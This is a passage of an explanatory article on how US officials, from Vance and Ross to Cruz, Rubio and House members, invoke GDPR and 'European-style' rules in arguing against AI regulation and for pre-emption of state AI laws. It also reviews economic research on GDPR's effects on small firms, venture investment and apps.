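# How US officials cite GDPR to oppose EU-style AI regulation

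## What did JD Vance say about GDPR in Paris, and what does the law require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on the use of personal data. It has applied since 25 May 2018 and is not a law about artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2025, senior US officials have cited it as a warning of what comprehensive AI regulation would do to American companies, especially small ones. Vice President JD Vance made this argument on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and technology companies that France hosted.

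### What GDPR requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, so a customer list counts and a log of website visitors usually does too. Nearly anything a firm does with such data is "processing", including storing it. The law therefore covers a two-person web shop as well as Google.

Under GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis to process personal data. There are six, including the person's consent, the need to carry out a contract, and a "legitimate interest" of the firm that the person's rights do not outweigh. People can ask the firm for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, object to some uses and in some cases demand deletion. The firm normally has a month to answer.

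A firm must also keep written records of what data it processes and why. Firms with fewer than 250 staff are exempt only if their processing is occasional, carries little risk and involves no sensitive data. Almost any business with a payroll processes data more than occasionally. A firm that discovers a data breach must tell the national regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

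GDPR applies to a company with no office in Europe if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. An American firm can therefore usually avoid being covered by blocking EU visitors.

*Data protection regulation*, an explainer from the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, puts the maximum fine at €20 million or 4% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. The flat sum is higher for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a company with turnover of €50 million faces a theoretical maximum of 40% of its turnover, while a very large one faces 4%. A lower tier, €10 million or 2%, covers failures such as missing records or late breach notices. Regulators must keep each fine proportionate, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what a small firm would pay. Still, the text supports the argument that the law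 looks more frightening to smaller companies.

The EU AI Act is a separate, newer law that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties depend on how risky a system or model is. It bans a few uses and imposes no duties on most everyday software.

### The speech

In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The transcript has 95 sentences and covers fifteen and a half minutes. He named GDPR in one sentence, about six minutes in, right after complaining about the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content.

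Vance criticized the DSA for its effect on large companies and the GDPR for its effect on smaller ones. "Many of our most productive tech companies", he said, have to deal with the DSA and its "massive regulations" on taking down content. For "smaller firms", he said, "navigating the GDPR means paying endless legal compliance costs or otherwise risking massive fines". He added that some firms had found that the easiest way to avoid this "dilemma" was "to simply block EU users".

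Vance made no other argument about GDPR. He named no firm, gave no figure for the costs and did not define a "smaller" firm. The EU defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff, and also sets a limit on turnover or balance sheet. The think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, took him to mean European companies as well as American ones, though he had introduced the passage with "US innovators of all sizes". Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) attached his sentence about blocking EU users to the quotation about the DSA and left GDPR out. In the transcript, the "dilemma" in that sentence is clearly the choice between GDPR's compliance costs and its fines.

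The only EU laws Vance named in his speech were the DSA and GDPR, and he never mentioned the EU AI Act. Reporters still heard an attack on European AI law. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) described him as railing against "excessive regulation" of AI by the EU. That reading is fair, since he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and asked "our European friends, in particular," for more optimism. But he criticized no specific AI rule. His examples of bad regulation came from privacy and content moderation, and he left the audience to apply them to AI.

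Vance spoke about incumbents, companies that already hold a strong position in their market, in two other parts of the speech. Near the start, he said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents in this space". Some eight minutes later, he said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often "the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent.

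The claim that regulation helps incumbents is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't fit Europe that month well. Two of the largest AI developers were pushing in the same direction as Vance. Bloomberg Government reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, had said a week earlier that Meta would not sign the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models, which he called "unworkable and infeasible". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also at the summit and told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. Vance's complaint about the DSA is also hard to square with the claim, because there the big American companies are the ones that suffer. Regulation can help incumbents under one law and hurt them under another, so the claim has to be shown law by law.

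### What the Europeans answered

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, spoke straight after Vance, who did not stay to listen, according to CSIS. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) defended the EU AI Act as a simplification because it replaced 27 national sets of rules with "one single set of safety rules across the European Union". Officials in Washington soon made the same complaint about differing state laws, while citing Europe as the example to avoid. Von der Leyen also said, "we have to cut red tape. And we will", but she did not mention GDPR.

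Emmanuel Macron, the French president, replied more directly when he closed the conference. "We need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress," he said, in Bloomberg Government's translation. Vance had treated regulation as an obstacle to innovation, but Macron argued that some of it is necessary because AI will succeed only if people have confidence in it, which rules can help build.

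Macron had promised at the summit that Europe would "simplify" its approach because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The day before Vance spoke, the Commission's head of digital policy, Henna Virkkunen, had agreed with industry that Europe has "too much overlapping regulation", according to the Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. So the Europeans had already conceded that their rules were too burdensome, but they disputed whether to cut them back or do without them.

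Efforts to cut back EU rules have since extended to GDPR itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package that would amend GDPR, the EU AI Act and other digital laws to cut compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 21 October 2026 member states agreed on a common position on the data protection part (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep GDPR's current definition of personal data (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). This is a negotiating position, and the duties described above still apply.

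The summit ended with a non-binding declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, as signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The United States reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections concerns GDPR or small firms, so the refusal is weak evidence of how seriously Washington took that part of Vance's speech.

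### Earlier and later complaints from Washington

Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in the first Trump administration, criticized GDPR before Vance did, attacking it in the *Financial Times* within days of the law taking effect in 2018. The Hill's *Trump Commerce chief* presented his article as a warning about trade, and Ross wrote that GDPR could "create unnecessary barriers to trade". He also wrote that compliance would exact "a significant cost, particularly for small and medium-sized enterprises", according to the full text, which Disspain (2018) copied to a mailing list in *ICANN takes legal action in respect to GDPR*.

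Most of the article covers Ross's other concerns, which were that drug companies could not send European trial data to American regulators, that health agencies could not share information during an Ebola outbreak, and that the police would lose access to the register of website owners. He also wrote that the administration supported GDPR's goal of protecting personal data and would work with the EU to implement it. He asked for clearer guidance soon.

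Democrats also made the argument about small firms, and applied it directly to AI law. In October 2022 the Biden administration sent European governments an informal paper on the draft EU AI Act, warning that some of the remaining duties could prove "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" (quoted in CEPA's *US and Europe look set to clash over artificial intelligence*). A year later, State Department officials analysed the version that the European Parliament had passed in June 2023. They warned that it would favour companies with the resources to pay for compliance and hurt smaller ones, and foresaw "a migration of jobs and investment to other markets". Bloomberg obtained the analysis, and the Borneo Bulletin reprinted its story as *EU’s AI policy will only benefit ‘Big Tech’, US warns*.

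This is nearly Vance's argument, made sixteen months before Paris and by the other party, but with a different target and remedy. The officials criticised the draft AI law itself, down to a line-by-line edit of certain provisions, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that they reasoned from GDPR. They wanted Europe to regulate risky uses of AI instead of how developers build models. One person familiar with the exchange said they had offered the comments in a spirit of cooperation. Bloomberg also noted that some American officials had begun to be more open to mandatory rules.

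The second Trump administration has been blunter. In a cable dated 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered American diplomats to lobby against foreign laws on the handling of personal data. Reuters saw the cable, and CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) reported on it. Rubio gave GDPR as an example of "unnecessarily burdensome data processing restrictions and cross-border data flow requirements". He said such laws raise costs, "limit Artificial Intelligence (AI) and cloud services" and can enable censorship. He had already told diplomats in 2025 to build opposition to the DSA.

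The reported passages of the cable concern the interests of American technology companies, many of them very large, that hold foreigners' data, and include nothing about small firms. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud computing expert, told Reuters that Washington was now "demanding that Europeans disregard their own data privacy regulations" where these could hinder American business. Within about a year, the same administration has opposed GDPR for the sake of both small firms and Silicon Valley's biggest companies.

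### The GDPR argument

None of these officials set out the full chain of reasoning in one place. Assembled from what they said, the GDPR argument runs as follows:

1. GDPR's costs fall hardest on small firms.
2. This helps incumbents and slows innovation.
3. Comprehensive AI rules would do the same.
4. So the US should reject such rules at home and resist them abroad.

The claim about small firms depends on the idea of a fixed compliance cost, one that does not grow in proportion to a firm's size. Suppose a lawyer, a set of records and a procedure for answering requests cost every firm €100,000 a year. That is 5% of turnover for a firm that takes in €2 million, and 0.001% for one that takes in €10 billion. Real costs grow somewhat with size, because a larger firm has more data and more customers asking about it, so how unevenly the burden falls depends on how much of the cost is fixed.

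A burden on small firms benefits incumbents only if small rivals shrink, leave the market or never start, and their customers end up with the large firms. Vance said that GDPR burdened small firms and, in a different part of the speech, that restricting AI would favour incumbents. He did not connect the two remarks or claim that GDPR had helped incumbents in this way.

Using GDPR to argue against AI regulation relies on an analogy, which is only as strong as the resemblance between the two kinds of law. The State Department officials of 2023 avoided this problem by reading the AI bill itself. That method seems sounder, but GDPR probably works better in a speech, because far more of the Paris audience would have clicked through a European cookie banner than read the EU AI Act.

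A listener can accept Vance's premises and still reject his conclusion. Rules that are expensive for small firms may still protect something worth the expense, and legislators can reduce the burden on those firms without dropping the rules. Ross, for example, was a US official who wrote that GDPR would cost small firms more, and he asked the EU for better guidance.

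## How did Ted Cruz and others in Washington turn Europe's example against state AI laws?

Vance was talking to Europeans about European law, whereas Senator Ted Cruz has used Europe mainly in the US debate, to argue that Washington should limit AI regulation and override state AI laws (known as pre-emption). Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Kraus (2026) judged in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that he may be the most influential senator on AI.

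Cruz bases his case on "Europe" and hardly mentions GDPR. He or his office invoked Europe in seven of eight statements and letters on AI between September 2023 and September 2025, and GDPR in none.

### Cruz's Europe

The earliest of the eight is Cruz's written statement for a 2023 hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. He wrote that Europeans had "made a mistake with their early regulation of the internet" and that Washington was about to copy them on AI.

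At a July 2024 hearing on privacy and AI, Cruz argued that European-style regulation hurts small firms. Under the "European model", he said, technocrats manage perceived risks until "only Big Tech with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists" is left (Senate Commerce Committee, *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*). He criticised an American bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, rather than GDPR, saying the bill would help large companies "at the expense of small businesses". He still wanted a national privacy law, modelled on the one in Texas.

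Morgan Reed, a witness at that hearing who lobbies for small app developers, objected in written testimony that the American bill, like GDPR, bans the processing of personal data without a listed legal basis. He called GDPR the "more permissive" of the two, according to the U.S. Senate record. Reed also opposed the bill's exemption for small businesses. He wanted them covered by a single national law, because exempt firms might still have to obey 19 state laws.

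Vance, then a senator, told Reed at the same hearing that over-regulation could "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". Later that month Cruz argued that this happens through "regulatory capture", in which AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government and then applaud the rules those people write (Senate Commerce Committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*). This mechanism differs from fixed compliance costs, and GDPR would be a poor example of it because large American technology companies lobbied to weaken that law.

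In November 2024 Cruz treated European influence as a possible crime. In a letter that PYMNTS's *Ted Cruz Seeks Probe into European Influence on US AI Laws* (2024) dates to 21 November, he asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. He pointed out that it had lobbied in Washington and was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco. The extracts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* deal mostly with the centre's British ties and political work. Cruz turned to China and censorship only at the end, warning that if the "radical left" carried over the EU's AI policies, it would carry over "its censorship capabilities as well".

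By 2025, Cruz could label American bills "European." In April he wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, about its work with state legislators. His press office announced that the group had pushed "European-style regulations" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*), though Cruz didn't mention Europe in the five-page letter.

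Cruz made the link to state law explicit on 8 May 2025, when he opened a hearing at which OpenAI's Sam Altman testified. He said America faced a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe" (transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman*). He traced state AI laws indirectly to Europe, saying that President Biden had tried to align American AI policy with the EU's and that Biden's executive order on AI had then "inspired similar efforts in state legislatures". He cited the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as a precedent for stopping these laws. He said that moratorium was set at ten years, though Congress had set it at three and later extended it.

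A month later, his committee's summary of a budget provision described the state laws the provision aimed to stop as "EU-style regulation". He did not use that phrase in his September 2025 framework, but he asked Congress to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules and to resist censorship by foreign governments (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*). The bill he released with it, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations but would not change state law.

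### Is the American economy 50% larger because Europe regulated?

Cruz's favourite evidence is a comparison of GDP. He said in September 2025 that the American and EU economies were "virtually identical" in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He said Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval" rules had killed its tech industry (Senate Commerce Committee, *We Must Do Both*).

The sizes are right. These are World Bank figures at market exchange rates, in trillions of dollars, with today's 27 EU members throughout:

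| Year | US | EU | US compared with EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 6.9 | 6.7 | about equal |
| 2008 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 9% smaller |
| 2018 | 20.7 | 16.0 | 29% larger |
| 2024 | 29.2 | 19.4 | 50% larger |

The timing fits this explanation poorly. Fifteen years after Europe supposedly chose the wrong approach, its economy was larger than that of the United States. More than half of today's gap already existed when GDPR took effect in 2018.

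Much of the swing comes from the exchange rate. A euro bought about $1.47 in 2008 and $1.08 in 2024, so the same European output was worth fewer dollars. After adjusting for differences in price levels (purchasing power parity), the gap was about 12% in 2023, according to *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's report for the European Commission.

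Part of the gap also comes from population, which has grown by roughly 31% in the US since 1993 and by 6% in the 27 EU countries. Even if output per person had grown equally fast in both places, the American economy would have grown by more than a fifth relative to the European one. The EU has also lost Britain, which was a member in 1993, and adding it back cuts the American lead in 2024 to a little over a quarter.

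Part of the gap is real, and technology accounts for much of it. Draghi found that, excluding the tech sector, European productivity would have grown about as fast as American productivity over the past twenty years. That supports half of Cruz's explanation, but he credits two causes, "tech and the shale revolution", and says that together they explain virtually the whole gap. Light internet regulation did not produce the shale boom, and Cruz has never said how much of the 50% he attributes to shale.

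Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made a similar claim. He said that the American and European economies were the same size in 2008 and that America's is now "about 75% bigger". His comparison is roughly right for the countries that use the euro, but not for the EU as a whole.

Cruz also said that EU firms get only 6% of global funding for AI startups, a tenth of what American firms get. He attributed the figure to "one EU Commission report", almost certainly Draghi's, which he said directly blamed the EU's regulatory approach.

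Draghi criticises the EU AI Act and, unlike Cruz, names GDPR, complaining that national authorities apply it inconsistently and that limits on the use of data raise costs and make it harder to train AI models. Cruz cited only regulation, but Draghi also blames a market still split along national lines, a shortage of venture capital and universities that rarely turn research into companies. His remedies include extra investment of €750–800 billion a year, much of it public, so he is not arguing for government to stand aside.

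### The House members who named GDPR

The clearest use of GDPR in Congress came at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired it, said the EU AI Act suffered from "many of the innovation-chilling effects we saw with the GDPR" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). He then asked whether Europe was targeting American innovators, since American companies had paid 83% of all GDPR fines. Those fines have fallen mostly on very large companies such as Meta and Amazon, so he was complaining on behalf of incumbents.

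Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, said that GDPR had "prevented some American companies from selling into the European market", according to the transcript in Hendrix (2025), *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation*. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce agreed and added that large companies can afford to meet several countries' rules, while small and medium-sized ones end up "locked out of those markets". This argument about exports shows why an American firm might resent a foreign law, but it has little bearing on whether Congress should pass one at home.

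Guthrie came closest to making the full GDPR argument when he asked two witnesses what would happen to "two people in the garage" if America had European levels of privacy regulation. Marc Bhargava of the investment firm General Catalyst cited a data-quality clause in the EU AI Act, and Heather cited that law's disclosure rules, but neither described what GDPR had done to a startup.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "false and disingenuous" to blame EU regulation for Europe's shortage of large tech firms. Her explanation follows that of Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, whose article "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" (2024) is in the hearing record. Bradford gives four main reasons for the gap:

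- European startups have less venture capital to draw on and depend more on banks, which dislike lending to a young company with no assets.
- Bankruptcy law in much of Europe is harsher on founders who fail, so fewer people take the risk.
- Different languages and national laws divide the market, so a firm that succeeds at home can't easily expand.
- The US has attracted more of the world's skilled migrants.

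Bhargava, whose firm invests on both continents, accepted most of this and pointed out that immigrants or their children founded 46% of Fortune 500 companies. But he thought regulation was also a cause, saying "it's not an either or". He said auditors had asked European AI companies in his portfolio for material on three models, and more than a year later the companies had "never really heard back". This is one investor's anecdote about unnamed companies, but his general point is hard to dispute, since Bradford's causes don't rule out regulation as another. Nobody at the hearing tried to measure how much regulation contributed.

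Bradford's point about Europe's divided market supports Cruz's case against state laws. If differing national laws stopped European startups from growing, differing state laws might do the same in America. Heather made a similar comparison, saying that Europe "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI by themselves. On this reading, Europe is a model for pre-emption, as von der Leyen's boast about replacing 27 sets of rules suggested. But the same reasoning also supports a single federal law that could be strict.

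### The moratorium

A week before the hearing, Guthrie's committee had approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Laws that didn't specifically target AI, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force. Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended it at the hearing. He said state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in five months, and that large companies could cope with a thousand laws but "two innovators in a garage" could not. He also said he had learned from privacy law that states defend their own rules once they have them, and so block a national standard.

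Amba Kak, of the research group AI Now Institute, replied that about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes. Startups would have to obey only the bills that became law, so the count of a thousand bills was a poor measure of their legal obligations.

Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, also objected that Republicans were suspending state laws before they had a federal framework to replace them. Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business, but thought a ban on them would remove the pressure on Congress to act. Darren Soto, another Florida Democrat, spoke of a 14-year-old from Orlando who had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot, and said that states had to act because Congress kept failing to.

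State lawmakers also raised legal objections to the ban, invoking the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the ban broke the Senate's Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budgetary provisions out of budget bills (Privacy Daily, *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*, 2025).

Cruz got around the Byrd Rule by making the ban a condition of federal funding. He first tied it to a $42 billion broadband programme. His revised version restricted states' access to a new fund (GovTech, *Ted Cruz Moves to Stop Texas, Other States From Regulating AI*), which his committee described as an optional $500 million programme. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this.

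Cruz then needed votes for the provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about children and musicians, agreed to a five-year version that exempted laws protecting them, then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Cruz voted with the majority, so the vote reflects the collapse of the deal more than the number of senators who oppose pre-emption.

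### What the incumbents wanted

Vance had warned about incumbents that ask for regulation, but in this case several were asking for less. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic was the main exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban was too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard.

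When Cruz published his framework that September, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had already embraced its light-touch approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025).

Lobbyists for small firms also wanted the moratorium. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that complying with many state regimes "on a paper-thin budget" had become a barrier to entry (Senate Commerce Committee, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*). A large company may also want to avoid a compliance cost that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. Still, if state laws protected incumbents, one would expect at least some of them to defend those laws, but the big companies mostly lobbied against them.

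Officials continued to make this claim after the vote. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has argued that differing state laws give larger companies more power. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, its chairman, Ted Budd of North Carolina, didn't mention GDPR but said many had feared that Biden's order was a "European Union-styled approach" that would suffocate startups (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI Enables Americans to Make the Best and Most of Themselves*).

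### Pre-emption since December 2025

In December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve by executive order part of what the Senate had refused to enact. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also revived Cruz's tactic of using broadband money as leverage, telling the Commerce Department to withhold some of it from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so the administration also asked Congress for a statute.

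Obernolte and Trahan, opponents in the moratorium fight, made the most detailed attempt. On 4 June 2026 they released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. This met the objection that Republicans had offered nothing in place of the state laws.

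Trahan's fellow House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

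A draft bill from Senate negotiators, reported in September 2026, would override state AI laws, but it would also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Republicans still use the European comparison. At a later House hearing on a privacy bill, Guthrie said, "We're not competing with Europe to regulate" (Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). But the comparison fits the new drafts badly. In May 2025, Cruz attacked Biden's order for laying the groundwork for audits and risk assessments, an approach he called European. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A federal power to block a model also looks much like the "prior approval" that Cruz said had killed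 Europe's tech industry.

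## Did GDPR burden small firms and favour large ones?

Economists have tested the first two steps of the GDPR argument, that the law burdened small firms and that it favoured large ones, and the evidence for the first is stronger. GDPR seems to have cost small firms more in proportion to their size, although most of the measured costs are modest. The evidence that large firms gained comes mainly from one market, the supply of advertising and tracking tools to websites, and much of the change there faded within months.

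### What compliance costs firms of different sizes

Suppose, for illustration, that GDPR costs every firm a fixed €50,000 a year. A firm earning €1 million then pays 5% of its revenue, while one earning €1 billion pays 0.005%, so the smaller firm's share is 1,000 times as large. If every firm also pays a second cost equal to 0.5% of its revenue, the totals are 5.5% and 0.505%, and the smaller firm's share is about 11 times as large.

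GDPR imposes both fixed and variable costs. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that a data protection officer, whom only some firms have to appoint, may cost about the same however much data a firm holds. The costs of answering customers' requests, securing data and being liable for a breach grow with the amount of data. Surveys cited in the paper put the total cost at between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest companies. The lower figure is hard to believe as typical, because even a firm with a turnover of €50 million, the EU's limit for a medium-sized firm, would be spending about 3% of its turnover.

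Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare about 37,000 firms that operated only in Europe or only in the United States. They estimated that two years after GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American ones.

The records don't include compliance costs, so the economists inferred them from firms' behaviour. They first estimated how firms adjust their mix of storage and computing when the price of either changes. They then calculated what rise in the price of data would explain the change in European firms' mix after 2018, allowing for the trend among American firms. The estimated rise averaged 22%, and fell steadily with firm size from 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms to about 14% for the largest fifth.

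Data is a small part of most firms' spending, so the 22% rise in its cost had a much smaller effect on their total costs. Demirer and colleagues calculate that total production costs rose by about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for other service firms and 0.1% for manufacturers.

These figures leave out fixed compliance costs, because a fixed cost doesn't change how much data a firm chooses to store. The study therefore can't confirm the mechanism the officials seem to have in mind. It does find that small firms did worse even on the costs that grow with size, which a simple fixed-cost explanation doesn't predict. Including fixed costs would presumably widen the gap. The sample also covers only firms that were regular cloud customers well before GDPR took effect, so it excludes any startup that GDPR discouraged from launching.

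Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied GDPR's effect on profits using accounts from 2011 to 2020 for 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries outside the EU. They compared industries that sell a lot to European consumers with industries that sell little. Profits at the most exposed technology firms fell by 2.1% after GDPR, while sales didn't change. Across all sectors they found no significant effect. The effect on technology firms was no longer statistically significant from 2019, and the expenses that rose were mostly non-recurring, so much of the cost probably came from preparing to comply.

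Frey and Presidente say in their abstract that smaller companies bore the main burden, but the evidence for this is mixed. When they measured size by number of staff, small firms lost about two percentage points more profit than large ones. Only small firms had a significant loss when size was measured by total assets, and there was no difference when it was measured by sales. "Small" here means below the national average in a database that over-represents large, old and productive companies, so a "small" firm can be much larger than a two-person startup. They urge caution about the result for these reasons, and don't insist that GDPR caused the fall in profits.

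*The GDPR effect*, an earlier version of the research, gave much larger estimates, with profits falling by 8% on average across all the firms in its sample. Tech Monitor reported a fall of about 12% for small IT firms and 4.6% for large ones, and quoted Frey as saying that GDPR had benefited bigger technology companies "at the expense of smaller ones". The 8% estimate has been superseded and does not appear in the published paper.

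Other researchers have also found little effect on sales. According to Frey and Presidente, Goldberg and colleagues estimated that online revenue fell by 0.6% in a sample of 1,500 firms, and Aridor and colleagues found no significant change in revenue at an online travel company.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, calls the measured effects "smaller than the rhetoric on either side" and treats the heavier burden on small firms as the robust finding. That seems a fair reading of the research on costs. The estimates vary considerably, but those that differ by firm size show a greater burden on small firms.

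### Fines and blocked users

Vance's warning about "massive fines" accurately describes the maximum the law allows, but small firms have rarely paid anything close to it. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines from the law firm CMS's database. The fines totalled more than €3 billion, including €1.95 billion from just two, €1.2 billion for Meta and €746 million for Amazon. A quarter of the fines were under €2,000, and Demirer and colleagues say these fell on small businesses. They also mention a jewellery manufacturer that paid €2,600.

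Meta's May 2023 fine was about 1% of its annual revenue, while a €2,000 fine would be 0.2% for a firm with revenue of €1 million. Regulators don't publish every fine, so the database may miss many small ones, and including them would lower the typical fine further. In May 2025, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, another very large fine for a very large company.

A small firm may still fear a fine it is unlikely to get. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer had withdrawn several small apps "in order to minimize the risk", and complained that the legal situation was uncertain. The survey missed anyone who had given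 up developing apps by then, so it may understate the effect.

Vance was also right that some American firms blocked EU users, but the best-known examples were newspapers. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, which then had the same owner, shut out European readers when GDPR took effect. That August, Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable in Europe. The reading app Instapaper also cut off its European users for about two months, but it belonged to Pinterest and was not a struggling startup.

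Nobody seems to have made a similar count of small technology firms, or a recent count of who still blocks Europeans. Vance's claim is true of "some" firms but untested for small ones. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) indirectly supports his logic. It found that websites with a few European visitors cut their use of outside technology suppliers more than those with many or none. Fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue, so a site with few European readers risks a lot for a small audience. Blocking those readers would be a more drastic response to the same problem.

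### Did investors back fewer startups?

Jia, Jin and Wagman studied venture capital deals in technology from 2014 to 2019 to see whether GDPR kept new rivals from starting. After GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals fell by 26% in the EU relative to the United States. First-round deals, which help new companies start, fell by about 18%. The fall was largest in the first six months, though part of it lasted into 2019.

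A comparison with the US can make an American boom look like a European slump, and American companies got a large tax cut in January 2018. Britain was also negotiating its exit from the EU. But Jia and colleagues found a similarly large fall when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, leaving out the US. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* also reports that the fall was especially pronounced for newer, data-related and consumer-facing companies. One would expect a privacy law to hurt such companies, and neither the tax cut nor Brexit easily explains why they were hit harder.

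A harder problem is that some investment may have moved from Europe to the United States. If an American fund turned down a startup in Berlin and backed one in Boston instead, the gap between the two regions would grow by two deals, although Europe had lost only one. Deals involving investors from outside the EU did fall more, by 22%, compared with 12% for deals involving investors from the startup's own country.

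Jia and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may attract investment by having laxer rules than its neighbours, even if all would be better off with strict rules everywhere. On this view, part of Europe's loss came from regulating when others didn't. This gives the US a selfish reason not to adopt similar rules, but Vance and Cruz gave a different one.

Later work on the same period focuses on American investors. An early version of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, by Jia, Jin and colleagues, found that these investors made fewer deals in the EU, but that joint investments, particularly those led by EU-based investors, partly offset the decline. The current version, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds that Americans became less likely to lead a group of investors or to fund a European company alone. A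 startup can therefore lose a well-connected backer even if it still raises the money.

### The dispute over missing apps

Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

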